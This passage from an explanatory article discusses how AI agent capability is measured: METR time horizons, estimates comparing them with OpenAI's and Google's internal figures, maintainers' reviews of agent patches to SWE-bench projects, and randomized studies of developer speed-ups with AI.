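Longer tasks are harder to measure, partly for practical reasons. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. Longer tasks are also less likely to have one right answer. A program can check whether code runs faster, but an expert has to judge whether an evaluation is worth using, and experts disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

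That same week OpenAI reported that its models do worse on jobs its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference using OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. At 80% success, Naam's estimate of the leading METR horizon on September 1 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

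Naam converted the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index; METR did not measure it. METR's 80% figure for Opus 4.6 in February was about an hour. If that figure doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about three hours by September, roughly 15 times OpenAI's figure. Models may have improved faster than that, but the conversion probably accounts for at least some of the 133-fold gap. When Naam used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

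An 80% horizon on real work is also very sensitive to bad requests. If a fifth of the jobs employees assign are impossible as stated, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80% success at any task length. Still, these explanations would have to account for a large gap, and the gap is in the same direction as METR's own findings on messier tasks.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

The file-size bug from the training section has an obvious right answer, but most patches also have to fit the project's style, leave other features working and be easy to read. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often agents' patches meet these requirements. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by Claude and GPT models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They weren't told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

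Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. They approved only 68%. METR divided the agents' results by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets

34 / 68 = 50%

After this adjustment, the agents still scored 24 percentage points lower than with automatic tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. They rejected some patches for style and other matters of quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. Other rejections were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem at all. Results were similar under a more lenient standard, which counted a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

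The study may also bear on OpenAI's complaint that tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be more common. For ordinary problems, the tests seem to accept bad patches more often than they reject good ones.

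The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Better instructions might fix many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and the evidence on whether the gap was growing or shrinking was weak. The study does show that a 60% score doesn't mean an agent will resolve 60% of a project's issues without further work.

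### Does an agent make developers faster?

A patch that needs revision can still save time, so METR has also timed developers at work. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. METR (2026) gives the results of the first experiment and its sequel:

| Experiment | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
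|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI made the developers slower in the first experiment, when the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It seems to have made them faster in the second, but both intervals include zero.

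METR considers the second experiment unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that required them to do half their work without it, and the pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% left some tasks out of the study. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

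Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the study, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. Timing was also a problem, because people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

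METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from November 30, tries a different design. Every participant had the same job, to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster, and eight hours of active working time. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Nobody could choose a convenient task or had to go without AI, and time spent waiting for an agent didn't count. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours:

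8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This speed-up is relative to another model, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown or added to the later gains. Faster code is also easy to measure, and agents do best on goals of that kind. A pilot on a single task doesn't show that a developer using Fable 5 finishes an ordinary week's work, which includes reviewing the patches, 1.8 times as fast.
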